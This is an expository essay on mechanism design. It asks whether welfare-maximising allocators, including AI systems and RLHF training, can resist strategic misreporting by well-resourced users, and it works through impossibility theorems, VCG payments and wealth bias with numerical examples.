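# Can AI systems that allocate by aggregated welfare resist strategic misreporting by well-resourced users?

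## How a welfare-maximising allocator works and how a false report misleads it

Institutions often have to divide something that too many people want, such as intensive-care beds, school places, research grants or hours on a computing cluster. One family of methods takes everyone's account of how much each possible share would benefit them, combines the accounts into a single number, which economists call social welfare, and chooses the division with the highest number. Mechanism design, the branch of economics and game theory that studies such rules, starts from the fact that the designer can't observe what people need and has to rely on what they reveal. If a bigger claim brings a bigger share, people have a reason to overstate. AI systems now do some of this allocation, so the question is whether they can resist misreporting by claimants who have more information, computing power, money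 or identities than everyone else.

The *allocator* is the system, human-run or AI, that decides who gets how much of a scarce resource. A *report* is whatever a user tells or shows the allocator about need or preference, such as a number, a ranking, a form, a document or a page of free text. A *misreport* is a report that differs from the user's true need or preference, made to get a better allocation.

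The problem is common. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) describes how, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the nonprofit GetUsPPE received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment within three weeks and relied on healthcare facilities' own reports of their needs. In the same period the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported concerns that states may have requested more supplies than they needed, and that unreliable figures made it harder to supply the worst-hit areas. In simulations, Salamat and colleagues found that a planner who ignores strategic reporting can lose far more than one who accepts the constraints of a rule that gives participants a reason to report honestly.

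### Welfare functions and the common scale

Take $n$ users, and write $u_i(A)$ for the benefit that user $i$ would truly get from an allocation $A$, and $\hat u_i(A)$ for the benefit that the user reports. The *welfare function* is the formula that combines the reported benefits into the one quantity to be maximised. Three formulas do most of the work in this field, and Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, sets them out together:

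$$W_{\text{sum}}(A)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat u_i(A)\qquad W_{\text{Nash}}(A)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\hat u_i(A)\qquad W_{\text{worst}}(A)=\min_{i}\,\hat u_i(A)$$

The plain sum is the utilitarian welfare function. The Nash product comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. The worst-off rule counts only the user who fares worst. These formulas can rank the same allocations very differently. The sum ranks a welfare of 101 for one user and nothing for another above 50 for each, while the other two rank it below. The sum is 8 for both (4, 4) and (2, 6), but the product is higher for the equal split, at 16 versus 12.

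Note the hats. The allocator maximises reported welfare, and people live with the true kind.

Adding up benefits also requires a unit that means the same thing for everybody. If one user reports in cents and another in dollars, the first user's benefits count 100 times as much in the sum. The worst-off rule has the same weakness, because changing one user's unit can change who appears to be worst off. The Nash product avoids this problem, because multiplying all of one user's figures by 100 multiplies every allocation's product by 100 and leaves the ranking unchanged. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) shows that in games, rescaling one player's payoffs changes how inefficient selfish play appears under the sum but not under the Nash product.

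Economists have long disputed whether a common unit of benefit exists. Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", and John Harsanyi argued the contrary in 1955. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) recounts both positions. Harsanyi showed that, given some axioms about rational choice under risk, a weighted sum of individual utilities is the only acceptable welfare function. But the theorem does not set the weights. For an AI allocator, the developer usually decides how much each person's utility counts.

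Designers often give everyone the same budget of points to spread over the options. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects the reasons for this, including a strategic one. Without a budget, a user who reports the highest value for every item gets every item if the allocator maximises the sum of reported values. A budget prevents this, but it also gives a user in desperate need of everything no more points than a user who would merely like some of it.

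### Three kinds of AI allocator

The welfare function can be in plain view or nowhere to be found, depending on how the allocator works.

An *optimiser with a stated objective* takes numerical reports and finds the allocation that maximises a published formula, so anyone can work out what a given report will do. One example is Spliddit, a website that people have used to divide goods among themselves. Aziz notes that its method for sharing goods rests on the Nash product.

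A *policy learned from data* also has an objective, but training encodes it in the weights of a neural network. Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*. Jobs arrive one at a time at a shared facility such as a computing cluster, and each owner reports the job's value, duration and resource needs. The network immediately accepts or refuses each job, having learned from simulated arrivals when to hold capacity back for a better one. On one simulated stream it achieved 97.8% of an upper bound on total welfare, against 89.0% for first come, first served. The network's decisions depend on reported values, while welfare counts true values. Owners may therefore exaggerate a job's value, or understate the work it needs, to get it accepted.

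A *language model that weighs written claims* may have no formula. Nevada's employment agency has been rolling out a Google-run AI tool for appeals over unemployment benefit, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The software compares a hearing transcript with earlier cases and the law and recommends a decision, which a human referee then verifies, as Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) explains. AI has also begun to sort written claims for research money, which, unlike unemployment benefit, comes from a fixed pot. An AI system cut half the applications to a British cybersecurity research call before any human had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash, CRANE, the body behind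 the call, said it would look at all of them again.

*LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025) uses a language model as the planner in participatory budgeting, where residents decide how to spend part of a town's money. The model infers what people want from their own words, or only from their age, education and location. This is attractive because most people describe their needs in sentences, not points. But a written description has no fixed unit and no fixed total to limit what a person can claim, and the model's scale for comparing descriptions is hidden and may not be stable. In *Street-Level AI* (2025), two runs of one model could rank the same homeless households quite differently.

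### The lie in a two-slot example

An optimiser with a published formula and equal point budgets is the cleanest of these designs to test. Suppose a computing cluster has one day slot and one night slot. Users R and S will get one each, and each spreads 10 points over the two to report how much they value them. We assume a point represents the same benefit to both users. R's true values are 6 for the day and 4 for the night, written (6, 4), and S's are (7, 3). The allocator chooses the assignment with the highest total of reported points.

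If both are honest, giving S the day slot and R the night slot scores 7 + 4 = 11. The reverse scores 6 + 3 = 9, so S gets the day slot.

Now R reports (10, 0). Giving R the day slot scores 10 + 3 = 13 and giving it to S scores 7 + 0 = 7, so the allocator gives it to R. R's true benefit rises from 4 to 6 and S's falls from 7 to 3, so the true total drops from 11 to 9. But the recorded total rises from 11 to 13, so an operator who monitors the objective would mistake this for an improvement.

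S can also misreport. If both users report (10, 0), the two divisions tie at a reported total of 10, and a coin toss decides between them. Each user's expected benefit is then 5, for an expected total of 10.

| | S reports (7, 3) | S reports (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| R reports (6, 4) | R 4, S 7, total 11 | R 4, S 7, total 11 |
| R reports (10, 0) | R 6, S 3, total 9 | R 5, S 5, total 10 |

The figures in the table are true benefits. R does better by lying in either column. Because the points have to add up to 10, the sum rule here gives the day slot to whoever puts more points on it. Anyone who prefers the day can therefore put all 10 there and never regret it, without knowing anything about the other user. Once R exaggerates, S does best to exaggerate too. Against a lying R, a *sincere* user, who always reports truthfully, gets 3, while a *sophisticated* user, who works out and sends the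 report that serves them best, gets 5.

So equal point budgets do not stop the lie. They stop R from claiming more in total, and R has no need to: moving points from night to day is enough. Nor does a different welfare function help. With honest reports the Nash product also gives S the day slot, 28 to 18, and after R's lie it gives R the slot, 30 to 0. The worst-off rule flips in the same way, from 4 against 3 in S's favour to 3 against 0 in R's. The Nash product is immune to a change of scale, which is a different thing from being immune to lies. (Charging R for the loss imposed on S would take the profit out of the lie, but then money has entered the rule.)

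The harm from a false report can also be much larger than the gain. Suppose R is nearly indifferent, with true values (5.1, 4.9), and S badly needs the day slot, with (9.9, 0.1). With the same lie, R gains 0.2 points and S loses 9.8.

### What it takes to be strategy-proof

A rule is *strategy-proof* if no user can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Write $x$ for the rule, $t_i$ for user $i$'s truth, $b_i$ for any report that user might send instead, and $b_{-i}$ for the reports of everyone else. The condition is

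$$u_i\big(x(t_i,b_{-i})\big)\;\ge\;u_i\big(x(b_i,b_{-i})\big)\quad\text{for every } i,\,t_i,\,b_i,\,b_{-i}.$$

The two-slot rule fails it: with S reporting (7, 3), the truth brings R 4 and the lie brings 6.

This is a demanding standard. Truth has to be best even for a user who knows exactly what everybody else has reported, and Gkatzelis, Psomas and colleagues (2023), in *Getting More by Knowing Less*, point out that real users seldom know that much. They work with a weaker condition, *Bayesian incentive compatibility*, under which truth only has to be best on average, given the user's beliefs about the others and provided that the others are honest:

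$$\mathbb{E}_{t_{-i}}\big[u_i(x(t_i,t_{-i}))\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{t_{-i}}\big[u_i(x(b_i,t_{-i}))\big].$$

A user who knows less should find fewer lies worth the risk. That helps a great deal for some rules, but it doesn't fix the two-slot rule. Say R believes that S's value for the day slot is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Honesty wins R the day slot 60% of the time, for an average benefit of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2. Reporting (10, 0) wins it every time, for a benefit of 6. Gkatzelis and colleagues prove that the same failure occurs in a wider setting, where a user may receive any number of goods. Even with equal budgets and a simple uniform prior, maximising the sum, the Nash product or the worst-off user's benefit leaves at least one user with a lie that benefits them on average.

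Another way to relax the standard is to tolerate small gains from misreporting. With benefits scaled from 0 to 1, a rule is $\varepsilon$-approximately strategy-proof if no misreport ever raises the liar's benefit by more than $\varepsilon$. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) gives this definition and notes that $\varepsilon = 0$ is full strategy-proofness, while $\varepsilon = 1$ rules out nothing. The two-slot rule meets the definition only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.98, which is almost no restriction. For example, if a user's true values are (9.9, 0.1) and the other user reports (9.95, 0.05), the first user gets 0.1 by reporting honestly and 9.9 by reporting (10, 0), a gain of 9.8, or 0.98 on the 0-to-1 scale.

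*Partial Strategyproofness* (2014) compares several other conditions weaker than full strategyproofness. Its own condition guarantees that honest reporting is optimal for users whose values for the different objects are far enough apart. These conditions leave gaps that matter for an allocator meant to serve everyone. The average condition assumes a user with ordinary beliefs, so it does not cover a user with inside knowledge. The approximate condition limits the liar's gain but not the victim's loss, which can be fifty times larger, as the example of the nearly indifferent R shows.

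### What makes a user well-resourced

In the two-slot case anybody can find the best lie. With more options, more rivals or a less transparent allocator, lying well takes resources that users have in unequal amounts. A *well-resourced user* has at least one of these advantages: more information about the rule and the rivals, more computing power, more money, more identities, or easier ways to produce evidence.

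A user who knows what others have reported can misreport more effectively. Suppose two users, R and S, each divide 10 points among three slots. Each slot goes to whoever puts more points on it, and a user can win more than one. R's true values are (6, 3, 1) and S reports (7, 1, 2). If R reports honestly, R wins only the second slot, worth 3. If R exaggerates without seeing S's report and sends (10, 0, 0), R wins only the first slot, worth 6. If R has seen S's report, R can send (7.1, 2.9, 0) and win both, worth 9 in total.

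Computing power substitutes for a formula when the allocator is a trained network, because a user can search for reports that happen to work. Training can penalise a network whenever a lie would have paid, but Dehghan and colleagues observe that such a penalty only discourages violations at the reports sampled in training. A profitable lie may sit somewhere nobody sampled. (They build the required behaviour into the network's structure for this reason, and charge accepted jobs.)

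A user with several accounts gets a reporting budget for each. If R can register a second account in the two-slot example, one account reports (10, 0) and the other (0, 10). Giving each account a slot then scores 20, more than any division that includes S, so R gets both slots. This is called *false-name manipulation*, which means taking part under several identities to get more than one identity would receive.

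In *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, Li and Qiu (2026) model claimants who can make themselves look more deserving than they are, but only by incurring a *falsification cost*. When an allocator asks for proof, this cost can keep people honest. R needs to shift just over one point to the day slot to gain 2, so lying would leave R worse off if each shifted point took more than 2 in trouble and paperwork. Someone who could produce the paperwork with a quarter of that effort would still gain by lying. Asking for proof therefore filters out people who find it hard to fake, and they don't necessarily have the weaker claims.

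Money differs from the other advantages because it can buy them. A user can spend it on advisers, computing time, accounts and documents, but can also win with money alone.

Suppose users report their values to the cluster in dollars instead of points. R runs a profitable company and would pay 60 for the day slot and 40 for the night. S is a student and would pay 7 and 3. Their needs haven't changed, and S still gets more out of the day slot than R does. But the reported totals are now 63 with R in the day slot and 47 with S there, so R gets it without misreporting anything. *Willingness to pay*, the most money a user would give for an allocation, rises with wealth as well as with need, and a total in dollars mixes the two.

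This is honest outbidding, which differs from lying even though S loses out equally in both cases. If the allocator knew R's true values, the false (10, 0) report would be useless, but the sixty dollars would still win. Strategy-proofness therefore protects S only against the lie. The mechanism that Dehghan and colleagues propose is provably strategy-proof, but it counts a job's value in the same units as the payment, so a richer owner can be accepted ahead of a needier one without lying. To resist outbidding, a designer has to change what the welfare function counts, for instance by going back to points or written accounts of need, which are the easiest reports to falsify.

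## Impossibility theorems on truthful allocation

The two-slot rule asked only for two numbers, but a richer exchange usually wouldn't remove the reward for lying, as a result from the 1970s called the *revelation principle* shows. This limit applies even though an AI system can interview every claimant for an hour, ask follow-up questions, compare the answers and bargain over the result, all at a lower cost than any office of human caseworkers.

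### Why a longer interview does not help

The allocation procedure can be of any kind, such as a form, an interview with many rounds, or a negotiation between software agents. User $i$'s *type*, $t_i$, is what they privately know about their own need. Each user has a plan $s_i$ for what to answer at every point, given their type, and the plan may contain lies. Together the plans lead to an allocation $h(s_1(t_1),\dots,s_n(t_n))$. Suppose the users have reached an equilibrium, so that nobody can do better by changing their own plan while the others keep theirs.

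Now replace the procedure with one that asks each user a single question: what is your type? The new allocator works out what each user would have said in the old procedure, and hands out whatever the old procedure would have handed out:

$$h^*(t_1,\dots,t_n)=h\big(s_1(t_1),\dots,s_n(t_n)\big).$$

A user of type $t$ would not gain by claiming to be type $t'$. The lie would bring that user whatever they would have got by following the plan for type $t'$ in the old interview. They could have followed that plan there too, but their own was already the best available. So honesty is an equilibrium of the new procedure, and the allocation is the same as before. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), written to explain that year's economics prize, sets out this proof and notes that the principle also covers procedures with several stages. Myerson's prize lecture,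 *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), describes the new allocator as a trustworthy mediator who questions everyone in confidence and then does their lying for them, so that in equilibrium "nobody can gain by lying to himself".

A questionnaire that rewards honesty could achieve anything that an interview achieves in equilibrium. So if no such questionnaire can reach some goal, no interview can either, however skilled the interviewer. Theorems about very simple rules therefore apply to elaborate AI systems.

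The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that users have worked out their best strategy. A long interview may well draw the truth out of users who have not, which leaves sincere users worse off against sophisticated ones. The second is that a user of type $t$ could have given every answer that type $t'$ gives. This fails if the interviewer asks for something that only type $t'$ can produce, such as a hospital's admission records.

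### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

The best-known theorem is about voting. Suppose a rule uses each person's ranking of the options to pick one, without using chance. Suppose also that people may hold any ranking and at least three options can win. Then the rule is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person always gets their favourite. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved this independently.

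Suppose a town must choose between a library, a pool and a park, and the park wins. The proof first shows that if one resident then submits a new ranking in which everything that was below the park is still below it, strategy-proofness requires the park to win again. Suppose the pool won instead. If the resident's old ranking put the pool above the park, they would gain by falsely submitting the new one. If the old ranking put the pool below the park, so does the new one, and a resident who truly held the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one.

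Now call a group *decisive* if an option wins whenever every member ranks it first. The whole town is decisive, as one can show from the previous step. Take any decisive group with at least two members and split it into two parts, Reds and Blues. Let them rank the options as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reds | library | pool | park |
| Blues | pool | park | library |
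| Everyone else | park | library | pool |

The park can't win. If it did, the Reds could move the pool to the top of their ranking, and the park would still win because they still rank it last. But then the whole decisive group would rank the pool first, so the pool would have to win. That leaves the library or the pool. If the library wins, it has beaten the park although only the Reds prefer it to the park. If the pool wins, it has beaten the library although only the Blues prefer it to the library. Either way, one part of the group has overruled everybody else on one pair of options, and similar steps extend this to every pair, so that part is decisive by itself. Repeating the split eventually leaves one person, who is the dictator. *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2018) shrinks decisive groups in this way, while *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) reaches the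 same result through coalitions that can block an option.

*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) shows that, with three options, a random lie by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or close to having only two possible winners. A user who can easily simulate the rule can therefore try reports at random and will eventually find one that benefits them.

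The theorem rules out less than its reputation suggests. It assumes that people may rank complete outcomes in any way, but a claimant for a computing slot usually cares only about their own slot. Letting claimants pick in a fixed order is strategy-proof, and nobody dictates the whole allocation, since the first to pick doesn't care who gets the rest. The theorem applies in full to decisions whose outcome everyone shares, such as how a town spends its budget or how a shared AI model should behave.

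### Lotteries, intensities and the assignment of goods

Allowing a voting rule to use chance adds few appealing strategy-proof options. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) gave some strategy-proof examples that he called unattractive. One adopts the first choice on a randomly drawn ballot, and another holds a majority vote between two randomly drawn options. He then proved that every strategy-proof lottery rule based on rankings is a random mixture of rules that each either depend on one voter's ranking only or confine the result to a fixed pair of options. If the rule must also never pick an option that everyone ranks below another, it must be a *random dictatorship*, which draws a voter by fixed odds and adopts that voter's favourite.

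A random dictatorship can leave every voter worse off than another option would. Suppose one voter values three options at (10, 9, 0) and another values them at (0, 9, 10). Choosing a voter at random and adopting their favorite option gives each an expected benefit of 5, while the middle option would give both 9. Gibbard showed that a strategy-proof rule that never selects an outcome when everyone would prefer some other lottery must be an outright dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always decides.

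These rules use only rankings. An allocator that maximises welfare collects numbers, which could in principle show that the middle option is worth 9 to both voters. Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 that the numbers don't help. Even when people report how strongly they feel, every strategy-proof rule that meets a weak unanimity condition is a random dictatorship, which uses the numbers only to identify each person's favourite. Dutta, Peters and Sen give a new proof of his theorem in *Strategy-Proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) proves the same result for rules that use a lottery to choose a set of options instead of a single winner.

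Hylland's theorem, like the voting theorem, allows people any preferences over complete outcomes. Lin Zhou's 1990 theorem partly addresses this limitation by covering goods that people keep for themselves. In Zhou's setting, at least three people each receive one of an equal number of objects, no money changes hands, and the rule may use lotteries. Zhou proved that no rule can meet all three of these conditions: it is strategy-proof, it treats people with identical reports alike, and it always chooses a lottery that nobody could improve on without hurting someone else.

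Adding a third slot to the computing cluster shows where the conflict comes from. Let R and S both have true values of (9, 1, 0) for the day, evening and night slots, and let T have (6, 4, 0). All three rank the slots the same way, so an allocator that uses only rankings gives everyone an equal chance of each slot, worth 3.33 to each of them. Everyone would be better off if T took the evening slot for certain, worth 4, while R and S tossed a coin for the day slot, worth 4.5 to each. The allocator can find this trade only if it uses the strength of people's preferences, and by Zhou's theorem any even-handed rule that always finds such trades will reward a lie in some situation. Maximising the plain sum of reported benefits always finds them, so the theorem applies to it too.

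### Money does not remove the conflict

If the system can charge users, the VCG mechanism makes honesty the best report and still picks the outcome with the highest total value, provided that people value each extra dollar equally. It charges each user the loss that their presence imposes on the others. But according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in 1979 that these payments do not in general balance the budget.

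A case with two users and one object is enough to see why. The object goes to whoever values it more. To make honesty best whatever the other user reports, the payments have to take a particular form: each user receives the benefit that the *other* user gets, plus an adjustment $g_i$ that depends only on the other's report. (The adjustment is normally negative, so that the winner pays.) If all the money is to stay between the two of them, the payments must sum to zero for every pair of values:

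$$\max(v_1,v_2)+g_1(v_2)+g_2(v_1)=0.$$

Let each value be 0 or 1, and write $G$ for $g_1(0)+g_1(1)+g_2(0)+g_2(1)$. Adding the equations for the cases (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives $1+G=0$. Adding those for (0, 1) and (1, 0) gives $2+G=0$. These contradict each other, so no balanced payments exist. An operator who owns the cluster can keep the payments, but a cluster run by its own users has a problem, because returning the surplus to them restores the reason to lie and wasting it is a loss.

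Payments can balance if telling the truth only has to be each person's best choice on average, given ordinary beliefs about the others. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found such payments in 1979, but some people would do better by not taking part in their scheme. If participation must also be voluntary, the allocation can no longer be guaranteed to be efficient.

Myerson illustrates this with a mediator who helps a buyer and a seller agree on a price. The object is worth 0 or 80 dollars to the seller and 20 or 100 to the buyer, with equal odds, and each knows only their own value. Suppose the mediator proposes the midpoint of the two reported values whenever the buyer's is higher. A seller whose true value is 0 then earns 30 on average by reporting it and 45 by claiming 80. The best plan that treats both sides alike and gives neither a reason to lie must block some mutually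 beneficial trades. When only one side is eager to trade (a seller at 0 or a buyer at 100), the mediator cancels the deal one time in six. This plan works only if the mediator keeps each side's report secret from the other. A seller with a value of 0 who learns that the buyer reported 100 would earn 50 by being honest and about 67 on average by claiming 80. A single leaked report can therefore make lying profitable again, and well-resourced users are the most likely to obtain one.

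Myerson and Satterthwaite proved the general result in 1983. If the buyer's and seller's values are independent and can fall anywhere in the same range, no voluntary procedure without outside money completes every trade that would benefit both sides. By the revelation principle, this includes every form of haggling. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences works through the case in which both values are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The best possible procedure then completes a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter. It loses seven in sixteen of the worthwhile trades but only about 16% of the possible gain, because the lost trades are those with the least to gain.

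### One dishonest labeler among many

Developers also aggregate people's preferences when they train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labelers compare pairs of answers, an algorithm infers from the comparisons what the labelers value, and training pushes the model towards answers that score highly on those values. Each labeler's comparisons are a report of their preferences, and labelers who disagree about how the model should behave have a reason to misreport. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when they do.

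In this model, an answer is a list of features, each labeler gives each feature a weight, and a labeler's benefit is the weighted sum. Suppose one labeler has weights (1, 0), another has (0, 1), and the AI can give answer A, with features (½, ½), or answer B, with features (¾, 0). If both labelers report honestly, A's total is 1 and B's is ¾, so the AI learns to give A and each labeler gets ½. If the first labeler instead reports (1, −1), pretending to dislike the feature the second one likes, A's total falls to ½ while B's stays at ¾. The AI then learns to give B, which raises the first labeler's true benefit to ¾ and lowers the second's to 0.

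One labeler's misreport can destroy almost all of the welfare, as a version of their construction in round numbers shows. Ten labelers each put a weight of 1 on feature one, and an eleventh puts a weight of 1 on feature two. Answer A contains 0.99 units of feature one. Answer B contains 0.01 units of feature two and 1 unit of feature three, which nobody values. With honest reports, A scores 9.9 and B scores 0.01. But the method accepts weights of up to 10, so the eleventh labeler can claim a weight of 10 on feature three. B then scores 10 and wins. True welfare falls from 9.9 to 0.01, and the labeler who lied gains 0.01.

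This worst case requires that one labeler be allowed to make a claim as large as everyone else's mild preferences combined. Requiring each labeler's weights to add up to 1 would stop this lie, but not all lies, as the two-slot example with equal point budgets showed.

Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that, with $k$ labelers, any strategy-proof training method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare in the worst case, no matter how much data it has.

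The proof treats training as an election in which labelers vote on the answers the model could give. Each labeler values their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and everything else at almost 0. A strategy-proof training method is then a strategy-proof voting rule, so by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem it must either always choose one labeler's favourite, making that labeler a dictator, or always choose from a fixed pair of answers. In the first case, the dictator's favourite may be everyone else's last choice, while the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The method then chooses an answer worth about 1 in total when another was worth almost $k$, the number of labelers. In the second case, all the labelers may share the same top two choices, both outside the pair, so the chosen answer is worth almost nothing.

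Lotteries do no better. In one example, every voter has a different favourite but the same second choice, which can be any one of a long list of options. A randomly drawn dictator never picks the shared second choice, and a randomly drawn pair of options seldom contains it, yet it is worth almost $k$ while every other option is worth about 1.

### What the theorems leave open

Each of these results assumes that people may have any preferences, but sometimes preferences have more structure. Suppose five groups must agree what percentage of a shared cluster to hold back for urgent jobs, and their ideal figures are 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90. Their preferences are *single-peaked* if each group has one ideal figure and likes a figure less the further it lies from that ideal on either side. The *median rule* picks the middle report, 30. If the group at 90 reports 100, the median stays at 30. If it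 reports anything below 30, the median falls, which it likes even less. Averaging the reports would give 42, and the group at 60 could raise that to 50 by reporting 100.

The median also maximises welfare if every group loses the same amount per percentage point, because it minimises the total distance from the groups' preferred figures. But if the group at 90 loses ten times as much per point as the others, the best figure is 90 and the median rule still picks 30. The rule can't take account of how much each group loses without giving groups a reason to overstate their losses. It also counts every account equally, so the group at 90 could move the result to 60 by registering two extra accounts.

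*Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt, 2023) proves that if the number of voters is odd and the allowed preferences guarantee that some option beats every other in a majority vote, then choosing that option is strategy-proof. With single-peaked preferences, it is the median voter's favorite option. This condition can hardly be loosened, because once a sufficiently connected set of preferences includes cases without a majority winner, only random dictatorships are strategy-proof.

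Kleine Buening and colleagues base their own remedy on the median. Their method estimates each labeler's weights from that labeler's comparisons, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then picks the behaviour with the best worst-case result across the medians those margins allow. If the estimates were exact, no labeler could gain by lying. For example, a labeler who wants more of a feature whose median weight is negative can't change the median's sign by claiming to want it even more. With limited data, a labeler may gain a little by lying, but the bound on that gain shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per labeler, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it.

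The method makes strong assumptions. Benefits must be weighted sums of features the developer already knows, and the model must be able to raise or lower each feature independently of the others. Scarce resources violate the second assumption, because more hours for one user mean fewer for another. The method is therefore much better suited to decisions about a model's style or values than to dividing a fixed stock.

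The welfare guarantee has a further problem. Its proof treats labelers as random draws from one distribution and infers that their median approaches their average as more join. This holds for symmetric distributions but not for lopsided ones. If 60% of labelers put a weight of −1 on a feature and 40% put +10 on it, the average is 3.4 and the median is −1, and adding more labelers in the same proportions doesn't close the gap. Cases like this, where a minority has intense needs, are the ones a needs-based allocator most has to get right.

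Ordinary RLHF may be closer to strategy-proof than these results suggest. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies the common practice of pooling comparisons without recording who made them. It shows that if benefits are weighted sums of features and the model meets the same mix of questions in use as in training, the trained model has the same average effect as one that answers each question by drawing a labeler at random and copying that labeler's choice. If honest labelers always pick the answer they prefer, a lie can only reverse a choice, which hurts the liar, so training approaches a strategy-proof rule.

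Labelers again gain by lying when their choices carry information about intensity. A labeler with a mild preference might honestly pick one answer 60 times in 100, but picking it 100 times moves the model further toward that answer. A stronger claim here always benefits the labeler a little more. The gain from exaggerating is small when labelers are decisive on every question.

This is consistent with the $1/k$ limit. If each labeler has the same chance of judging every question, training approaches a random dictatorship, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship's share of the best possible welfare can be arbitrarily small. In their data on kidney allocation, food distribution, moral dilemmas and chatbot answers, the welfare loss was limited. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which choice was better and differed in how strongly they felt. But those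 people were judging how to treat others. Patients competing for the same kidney would disagree about which choice is better, since each wants the kidney for themselves.

Apart from restricted preferences, payments are the best-developed exception, but they leave the budget unbalanced and give the rich an advantage. Checkable facts are another exception because they can keep one type from imitating another, a step the revelation principle relies on. A hospital can claim any number of ventilated patients in an interview, but it can't easily produce records of patients it never had.

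The last exception is to tolerate small gains from lying. Together with restrictions on preferences, this lets the median method avoid the $1/k$ limit. But a small gain for the liar can mean a large loss for others, as with the nearly indifferent R. The eleventh labeler gained a hundredth of a point and destroyed nearly all the welfare.

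## Payments that make honesty pay, and why they favour wealth

An operator who can charge money can get around most of these theorems with the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed in stages between 1961 and 1973.

### Why truth is the best report

The mechanism chooses the allocation with the highest reported total, $A^*$, and charges user $i$

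$$p_i=\max_A\sum_{j\neq i}\hat u_j(A)\;-\;\sum_{j\neq i}\hat u_j(A^*).$$

The first term is what the others could have had if $i$ had stayed away, and the second is what they get with $i$ there. If we measure benefits and payments in the same unit, user $i$ ends up with

$$u_i(A^*)-p_i=\Big[u_i(A^*)+\sum_{j\neq i}\hat u_j(A^*)\Big]-\max_A\sum_{j\neq i}\hat u_j(A).$$

Nothing $i$ reports can change the last term, so $i$ wants the bracket to be as large as possible. The bracket is $i$'s true benefit plus the others' reported benefits. The allocator maximises this sum if $i$ tells the truth, so a lie can't make it larger, whatever the others report.

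In the two-slot example, R's true values are (6, 4) and S's are (7, 3). If both report honestly, S gets the day slot and pays 2, because R would have had 6 without S and now has 4. R pays nothing. If R lies and reports (10, 0), R takes the day slot and pushes S down from 7 to 3, so R owes 4. That leaves R with 6 − 4 = 2, instead of the 4 R would have had by being honest.

R can still raise S's payment from 2 to 3.8 by reporting (6.9, 3.1), although R loses the day slot as before. R gains nothing from this unless R gets a share of what S pays, so returning the surplus to the users, as in the budget-balance theorems, brings back the reason to lie.

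Payments also limit which welfare functions an allocator can use. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that when at least three outcomes are possible and people may value whole outcomes in any way, payments can make a rule strategy-proof only if it maximises a weighted sum of benefits, possibly with a fixed bonus for some outcomes. The Nash product and the worst-off rule don't qualify. In narrower problems, such as deciding who gets a single slot, payments can make more rules strategy-proof.

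### The same example in dollars

In the version with dollars, the company R would pay (60, 40) and the student S (7, 3). R reports honestly, still wins the day slot, and pays $4, which is what S loses by not getting that slot. Measured in the original points, total benefit falls from 11 to 9, as it did when R lied and there were no payments.

The charge no longer deters R because it equals the harm to S in dollars, and a dollar is worth less to R than to S. R values one point of benefit at ten dollars, so paying $4 is equivalent to losing only 0.4 points. Users still have no incentive to misreport, but the slot goes to the wrong person.

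In theory, the allocator can easily fix this by multiplying R's reports by 0.1 before adding them up. S then gets the day slot again and pays 2, and the proof still works as long as R's report doesn't affect the weight. But somebody has to set the weight, and if the allocator asks R how much a dollar matters to R, R will claim to be poor.

### When a planner should depart from market prices

A planner who can't tell rich from poor can still decide how much work to leave to prices. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, compared a market-clearing price with the crudest alternative, an equal ration for everyone. In his model, a person who faces the price $p$ buys

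$$x=A-B\lambda p+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is that person's need relative to the average and $\lambda$ is how much an extra dollar matters to them. It averages 1 and is higher for the poor. The ideal allocation gives each person the average supply plus their own $\varepsilon$. An equal ration ignores need, so its mean squared error is the variance of $\varepsilon$. A price responds to need but also to wealth, and its error is $B^2p^2$ times the variance of $\lambda$. The price therefore does better when

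$$\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)>B^2p^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\lambda).$$

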